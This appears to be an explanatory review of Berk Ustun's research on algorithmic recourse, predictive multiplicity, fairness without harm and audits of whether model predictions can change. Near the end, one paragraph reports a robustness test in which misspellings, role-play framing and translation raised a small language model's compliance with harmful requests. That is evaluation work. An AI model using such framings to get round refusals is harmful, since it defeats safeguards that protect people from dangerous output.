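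When places are limited, applicants who act on recourse recommendations may still be rejected, even if the model hasn't changed. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four applicants for two places and a cutoff score of 0.51. The two rejected applicants raise their scores to about 0.51 and reapply, but a stronger newcomer takes one of the places. Ceccon and colleagues trained a system to recommend targets that would stay valid for a set period. They tested it in simulations where applicants' features had no causal effects on each other.

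The original method is also hard to extend to complicated models. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 recourse methods and grouped the original with those that guarantee the best solution and obey complex rules about what is feasible. These methods can become extremely slow on large data sets or deep neural networks. Faster methods search by gradual adjustment, but they may recommend impossible changes and cannot prove that a person has no recourse.

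### Equally good models, different predictions

An applicant's options may also depend on which of several similarly accurate models the lender happened to choose. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, searched for actions that would satisfy every model in such a set. Success could fall substantially as the models became more varied, and sometimes no single action could satisfy them all.

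Ustun had helped to define the underlying problem in work with Charles Marx of Haverford College and Flavio Calmon of Harvard. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, used "predictive multiplicity" for the existence of models that are about equally accurate but give the same person different predictions. They started from the linear classifier with the fewest errors on the training data. Its competitors were all the linear classifiers with an error rate at most slightly higher. They then defined two measures:

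- Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction changes under at least one competitor.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that can change when the user switches to a single competitor.

In their example, 100 people have two yes-or-no features, with 25 people for each combination. The event happens only to people who have exactly one of the features. A linear classifier can get at most 75 people right, and four different ones reach that limit, each wrong about a different group of 25. Switching from any one of them to another changes 50 predictions, so the discrepancy is 50%. The ambiguity is 100%, because everyone's prediction depends on the choice of model.

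Marx and colleagues calculated ambiguity with integer programming software that finds, for each person, the most accurate classifier that reverses that person's prediction. The person counts as ambiguous if that classifier's error rate is within the limit. With a limit of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across eight data sets on recidivism and pretrial release. In data on 5,380 people from an investigation of COMPAS, ambiguity was 44% for predictions of rearrest, and the discrepancy was 17%. These figures describe models that Marx and colleagues built, not COMPAS itself. When they instead compared 1,100 regressions, they found an ambiguity of only 10%, so an ordinary check can miss most of the conflict.

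This weakens a common justification for individual decisions, in which a court, for example, defends a prediction by citing the model's accuracy. For one person in the COMPAS data, two models with the same error rate on new cases, 33.4%, made opposite predictions. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer either model, and neither does an explanation of how the chosen one works. A certificate of optimality does not resolve the choice either, because it covers only the training data.

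A person counts as ambiguous even if only one unusual classifier disagrees, so an ambiguity of 44% does not mean that 44% of the predictions were as uncertain as a coin toss. Discrepancy is the better guide to what would happen if a court changed models, because it counts only changes that a single model would produce. Marx and colleagues recommended reporting both measures alongside the error rate. Institutions could then give people with conflicting predictions the benefit of the doubt, or decide not to use a model at all.

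Jamelle Watson-Daniels and David Parkes of Harvard worked with Ustun to extend these measures to probabilities. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, show two models that agree on every yes-or-no prediction but give the same person risks of 9.3% and 40.0%. In the following results, a conflict means a difference of at least 20 percentage points from the original estimate:

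| Prediction | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Sleep apnea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest | 51.4% | 5.4% |

In the sleep apnea example, almost everyone's risk could shift by 20 points under some competing model, but no single replacement would shift more than 1.2% of people that far.

The conflicts affected some groups more than others. For predictions of violent crime, Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people. For the risk of any rearrest, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found an ambiguity of 98% for Hispanic people, 49% for white people and 39% for African Americans. In artificial data, they found that a minority group whose features followed a different pattern from the majority's was more prone to conflicting estimates.

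### Models that each group would prefer

If one model fits some groups badly, a developer could give each group its own model. Many methods for fair machine learning instead aim for parity, which means treating groups the same or making equally accurate predictions for them. In *Fairness without Harm*, Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) accepted parity as a goal for hiring and sentencing. They argued that the relevant principles in medicine are to do the best for each patient and to do no harm, and that parity can conflict with both.

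They illustrate the conflict with two groups of about 600 people whose features predict opposite outcomes. A pooled model, which ignores group membership, fits the slightly larger group. Its error rate is 33% for that group and 67% for the other. Requiring equal accuracy makes both error rates 50%, which helps the smaller group by harming the larger one. With a separate model for each group, both error rates are 33%.

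Separate models can also do harm, because a small group may have too little data to train a good one. Ustun and colleagues therefore set two conditions. A group's own model must be at least as accurate for that group as the pooled model ("rationality") and as any other group's model ("envy-freeness"). A group that wants accurate predictions then has no reason to hide or lie about its membership. Both conditions concern accuracy on new cases and apply to groups as a whole, so an individual member may still be worse off.

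Their procedure starts with the pooled model and splits the population one attribute at a time. It might give women one model and divide men into young and old. It then checks the resulting sets of models on data not used for training and discards any set that clearly violates a condition. On five data sets, the version that directly minimized errors produced no statistically significant violations in the final test. The largest improvement for any group was 30.8 percentage points in the sleep apnea data, but only 2.2 points in the rearrest data. Because the procedure treats a set of models as harmless unless the evidence shows otherwise, it can miss harm to small groups. It also allows gaps between groups to grow as long as no group loses accuracy, and gaps did grow in two of the five data sets.

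Ustun continued this work after leaving Harvard. In *When Personalization Harms Performance* (2022), Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun studied medical models that ask for group attributes such as sex or age. They found that these models often do not improve predictions for every group that provides the information, and that developers can check for this by training one additional model. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (2023), which Ustun co-wrote, describes systems that let people decline to report group attributes. These systems must be designed so that reporting the attributes improves expected performance.

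Other researchers have tested the limits of separate models. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) reports that separate models for each gender or age group did not beat a pooled model on a collection of skin images. That test left out the step in which Ustun and colleagues choose the attributes to split on, so it is stronger evidence against simple separation than against their full procedure. Another limitation is that developers often have no data on sensitive attributes. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) presents a method that finds groups without using those attributes and trains a model for each.

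## Testing whether predictions can change: the work at UC San Diego

Ustun's recourse method from his Harvard years starts with a person whom a model has already rejected. At San Diego, he turned to auditing models before anyone uses them, to find fixed predictions, which no possible action can change. Kothari and colleagues call this recourse verification. The audit only has to find one possible action, however difficult, that leads to approval, or prove that none exists.

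Fixed predictions occur in real systems. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) cites a liver allocation model in the United Kingdom that kept young patients from getting a transplant, however ill they were.

Nobody has to intend this. Kothari and colleagues give an invented example with 150 borrowers and two yes-or-no features:

| Applied before | Aged 60 or over | Did not repay | Repaid |
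|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 | 25 |
| No | Yes | 11 | 25 |
| Yes | No | 12 | 25 |
| Yes | Yes | 27 | 15 |

The most accurate classifier approves everyone except the last group. Its 42 members cannot get younger or undo an earlier application, so their denial is permanent, even for the 15 who would have repaid.

### Reachable sets

Ustun developed the first auditing method with Avni Kothari of UC San Francisco, Bogdan Kulynych of the Swiss university EPFL, and Lily Weng. The method lists a person's reachable set, which is all the feature values the person could have after a possible action. The auditor then runs the model on every point in the set. A single approval proves that the person has recourse, and a denial at every point proves that the prediction is fixed. Because the list does not depend on the model, the method works on black-box models, and the auditor can reuse the list to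 compare many models.

An integer program builds the list by finding the smallest possible change, recording it, excluding it and searching again until no possible changes remain. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so the program treats features separately unless a rule links them. Age and years of account history, for example, must rise together. If the program runs out of time and the model has denied every point found so far, the result is inconclusive.

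Sometimes a model's error rate is enough to prove that people have recourse. In the invented example, the last group contains 15 of the 90 people who repaid. A model that rejects fewer than 15 of those 90 must approve at least one person in the group. Since everyone in the group has the same features, it must approve them all.

Kothari and colleagues audited three types of model on public lending data. They used only rules that apply to everybody, such as the rule that age cannot fall. The table gives the share of rejected people with a fixed prediction:

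| Data | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans (5,842 people) | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit (1,000 people) | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit (120,268 people) | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

XGBoost and random forests both combine many decision trees. On the home equity data they were about equally accurate, with an AUC of roughly 0.78, so a lender could have reduced the number of fixed predictions with almost no loss of accuracy by choosing XGBoost. But the share of fixed predictions can vary even within one type of model. In a later study by Ustun's group, an XGBoost model for the same data gave fixed predictions to 53.1% of the people it rejected. The results for the other two types of model did not change, so the researchers probably trained XGBoost differently.

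The audit also exposed a weakness in Ustun's 2018 integer program. In this comparison, the program could not enforce rules that link several features, and it recommended impossible actions to 41.1% of the people whom the logistic regression rejected on the home equity data. When Kothari and colleagues kept only the simplest rules, about 99% of rejected people appeared to have recourse, so an auditor who leaves out the complicated rules can miss nearly all the fixed predictions.

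The proofs require features with a limited number of separate values, so the researchers had to divide amounts such as income into bands. A model can also be unsafe despite a good audit result. The general rules omit obstacles such as illness or caring for a relative, so some people who passed the audit may have no recourse in practice.

### Confined regions

Reachable sets cover only the people in the auditor's data, and the next applicant may have a combination of features that nobody in the data had. Connor Lawless and Madeleine Udell, both of Stanford, therefore worked with Weng and Ustun on a method that looks for confined regions, which are areas of possible feature values where every prediction is fixed. They called it ReVer, for region verification.

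ReVer works on linear classifiers and searches for the largest confined "box", a set defined by a range for each feature. A box reads as a simple rule, such as "male and aged 21 to 25". To prove that nobody in a box has recourse, ReVer uses Farkas' lemma, a result from 1902. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, the lemma guarantees that multiplying each one by some nonnegative number and adding them up can produce a contradiction. For example, if an applicant needs seven more points and can gain at most six, the conditions are gain ≤ 6 and −gain ≤ −7, which add up to 0 ≤ −1. ReVer chooses the box and the multipliers together. Lawless and colleagues proved that, for most common rules about possible actions, dropping the requirement for whole numbers doesn't change the answer, and this makes the search much faster. On their data it took less than five seconds on average.

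On the home equity data, they audited 155 groups that shared the same unchangeable features. In 37.4% of the groups, auditing the people in the training data wrongly indicated that everyone had recourse. Testing 100 random points in each group reduced this error rate to 12.3%, and to zero on two other data sets. On a set of Twitter accounts, however, random testing wrongly indicated that no one had recourse in a fifth of the groups. ReVer makes neither mistake because it proves its answers. But it considers everyone who could exist, so some of the people it finds may never apply for a loan.

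Lawless and colleagues used ReVer to test a risk score developed by Pennsylvania's sentencing commission. The score uses 37 features, including age and sex, and counts an offender as low-risk below five points. The researchers let every feature except age and sex change in any logically possible way, and asked whether any group could never be low-risk. They found two such groups without using any data on offenders. A later paper describes the finding as covering every male defendant under 21, whatever his criminal history.

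This complicates Ustun's earlier case for simple models, because a simple form makes such a flaw easy to check for, but somebody still has to think of checking. Anyone could have added up the points for young men and seen that they reached the cutoff regardless of the rest of their record. Experts had scrutinized the score and outside auditors had reviewed it periodically, but the problem went unnoticed.

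### Responsiveness verification

The third method extends the audit to features with a continuous range of values and to actions with uncertain effects. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, sample reachable points instead of listing them all. Harry Cheon and Meredith Stewart of UC San Diego led the work, with Kulynych, Weng and Ustun. They define responsiveness as the probability that a possible change to the inputs gives a chosen target output:

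ρ(x) = P(f(x′) is a target output)

Here x stands for the current features, f for the model and x′ for a random reachable point. The auditor specifies which actions are possible and what side effects they may have. By default, every possible action is equally likely. The auditor then only needs to query the model, and estimates ρ as the share of sampled points that give the target output.

Suppose an auditor wants to show that responsiveness is below a threshold τ, with at most a probability α of saying so wrongly. If responsiveness were actually τ or more, each sampled point would miss the target with probability at most 1 − τ. All n points would miss with probability at most (1 − τ)ⁿ. Making this smaller than α requires:

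n > log α / log(1 − τ)

For α = 0.05 and τ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the auditor needs at least 299 points, none of which has the target output. If one point has it, the minimum rises to 473.

A responsiveness below 1% does not prove that a prediction is fixed. If one in every 1,000 possible actions leads to approval, a sample of 299 points would miss it about 74% of the time, but an applicant who was told about that action could still choose it. Sampling therefore lacks the certainty of the reachable-set method, but it can be used more widely. Finding one approved point does prove that recourse exists, provided the action is possible.

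Cheon and colleagues first applied the test to rearrest predictions, using records of 29,400 people from New York State. They asked whether clearing the criminal record of someone predicted to be rearrested would change the prediction. Nobody can erase past arrests, so they were testing what the model relies on, not looking for advice to give people. They report that the prediction could not change for 17.3% of those predicted to be rearrested. However, their count of 5,084 such people is 17.3% of everyone in the data, so the correct share is probably higher. When they removed one rule at a time, the largest gains in responsiveness came from letting age at release and a label for drug abuse change.

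In content moderation, the aim is the opposite. The operator of a bot (an automated account) should not be able to pass it off as human by changing how often it posts. Cheon and colleagues compared four ways of choosing a bot detector for Twitter:

| How the developer treats manipulation | Predictions that manipulation could change, as estimated | Actual share | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 63.0% | 60.0% | 0.763 |
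| Uses only features that operators cannot change | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.570 |
| Checks with simplified rules | 0.0% | 57.1% | 0.754 |
| Checks with the full rules | 9.9% | 9.9% | 0.727 |

Dropping every changeable feature made the detector only slightly better than guessing. The simplified check was worse in one respect, because it would have led the developer to believe that a vulnerable model was secure. With the full rules, 76 of 901 candidate models passed, and the best of them lost little accuracy. The "actual" shares assume that the full rules correctly describe what operators can do.

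The last test measured how often language models complied with harmful requests from a benchmark. OLMo 2 7B looked safest at first, complying with only 22.7% of the requests, compared with 27.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Cheon and colleagues then added misspellings, framed the requests as role-play, or translated them into Chinese or French. OLMo's compliance rose to more than 54% with misspellings and with either translation, while Llama's never exceeded 30%. Each change was also tested for compliance below 40%, and Llama passed for all four while OLMo passed only for role-play. These are small models from 2024, so the result mainly shows that a static benchmark can rank models incorrectly.

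### Who decides what is possible

All three methods depend on somebody's description of the possible actions. In the rearrest study, a rule that treats the drug-abuse label as permanent was one of the two main causes of fixed predictions, although people do recover from addiction. An auditor employed by a lender could also hide fixed predictions by assuming that applicants can do more than they can.

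Cheon and colleagues recommend repeating the test under several plausible descriptions. If a prediction is unresponsive under all of them, their differences do not affect the conclusion. If it is unresponsive under only some, there may be a problem, and the auditor has to decide which description is right. The analysis may also show that no reliable conclusion is possible. Repeating the test shows how the result depends on assumptions, but someone still has to choose which descriptions are plausible.

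Audits also leave the developer to fix any problems they find. Other researchers have tried to build recourse into training. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) lets a developer request, for example, that 70% of rejected people have a low-effort way to get approved. In simulations, the method guaranteed that rate in 11 of 12 settings, compared with 2 for the previous method. But it assumes that people can change each feature separately. Kothari and colleagues had found that recourse looks almost universal under assumptions of this kind, so a model trained this way still needs an audit with realistic rules for how features can change.

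### Reasons without recourse

Many lenders use SHAP or LIME to choose the reasons in their legally required denial letters. These methods score how much each feature contributed to a prediction. SHAP divides the prediction among the features, and LIME fits a simple model to the predictions for similar cases. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2024) argues that the resulting letters often contain "reasons without recourse", because a feature can matter a great deal to a prediction even when changing it would not lead to approval.

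Their alternative scores each feature by the share of possible changes to it that lead to approval. In their example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1, while age scores 0.

On the home equity data, 41.0% of the people rejected by a logistic regression could get approved by changing one feature. Another 36.8% had to change at least two, and the remaining 22.2% could not get approved through any change available to them. Explanations with four reasons listed no feature that could get the person approved by itself in 77.3% of cases with SHAP and 92.7% with LIME. Removing unchangeable features from the lists lowered these figures only to 70.3% and 76.8%.

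The comparison is somewhat unfair to SHAP and LIME, which were not designed to find recourse, and some of the "unresponsive" features might help an applicant who changes two features at once. But the figures show that lenders cannot assume a list of important features will also work as advice.

Knowing which feature to change may not be enough either. With an XGBoost model, one applicant using 99% of their available credit could get approved by reducing this to 66%, but not to 55%. Another could get approved only by earning less. Cheon and colleagues suggest stating the necessary amounts in such cases. With a linear model, a larger change could not undo the benefit of a smaller one, but the model could still favor applicants who earn less.

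They also propose withholding explanations from people who cannot change their predictions and alerting developers or regulators instead. This would spare applicants useless effort, but it conflicts with the duty to give every rejected applicant reasons. Those reasons also have other uses, such as helping people find errors in their records. It would be better to give applicants the reasons and tell them plainly that no change they make would reverse the decision.

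### Can explanations expose discrimination?

Explanations are also meant to reveal discrimination. Ustun tested whether they do with Julian Skirzynski and the philosopher David Danks in *Discrimination Exposed* (2025). They trained the participants and controlled their beliefs, so inexperience or mistaken assumptions are less likely to have affected the outcome. The explanations still did not help people detect discrimination, as Ustun (2025) announced on Bluesky.

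A failure under such favorable conditions is stronger evidence than a failure in a busy office would be. Ustun's sentence is still too general, because other experiments have found that explanations sometimes help. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), people judged hiring decisions more unfair when the explanation was openly discriminatory than when it cited the applicant's experience or when there was no explanation. Few employers would give such an openly discriminatory explanation, since basing a hiring decision on gender is illegal in the US.

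In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations helped participants recognize an unfair model when it used a protected feature directly, but made no significant difference when the bias came through a proxy, a feature that stands in for the protected one. Even when participants noticed the unfairness, their own decisions treated men and women less equally than decisions made without explanations. Dodge and colleagues (2019) compared four styles of explanation and found that explanations of individual decisions exposed differences in fairness between cases better than general descriptions of the model did.

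More information can even make people rely more on a discriminatory model. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), people who received the most material about such a model followed its predictions 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They were also more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Together, these experiments suggest that explanations can expose openly stated discrimination but are unreliable when it is hidden. Regulators have more reason to worry about hidden discrimination, because companies have a strong incentive not to state it openly.

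### Ustun's public positions and the meaning of "safety"

Ustun's central public position is that people should have some control over the decisions models make about them. In the 2020 talk *Actionable Recourse in Machine Learning*, Ustun said that consumers should be able to change a model's decision about a loan, credit card or insurance, because otherwise they "lack control over a decision that affects their livelihood". In a seminar at San Diego, *Recourse in Machine Learning*, Ustun attributed the loss of recourse to widespread practices in model development.

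Kothari and colleagues argue that access to credit and jobs deserves protection even at some cost, and that in lending there may be no cost. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so a group the model always rejects can never show that it is creditworthy. They cite an estimate of 26 million "credit invisible" Americans, the kind of customer Petal was founded to serve.

Cheon, Ustun and their coauthors would keep explanations, but they want the rules to specify what an explanation must contain and to require methods that support recourse where recourse is the aim. For discrimination, they point to audits and the search for less discriminatory models. Using explanations for recourse and audits for discrimination fits the experimental evidence, since an applicant sees only one decision while an auditor can compare thousands.

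Ustun lists safety first among the research subjects on a Bluesky profile, ahead of interpretability and fairness. In the San Diego papers, safety means avoiding harm from models whose outputs change too easily or not easily enough. A bot detector is unsafe if a bot's operator can easily fool it, and a lending model is unsafe if rejected applicants can never get approved. In the language model test, safety has the more familiar meaning of whether a model refuses harmful requests. All of these papers deal with failures in ordinary use, and they contain no claim about whether more advanced AI could escape human control.
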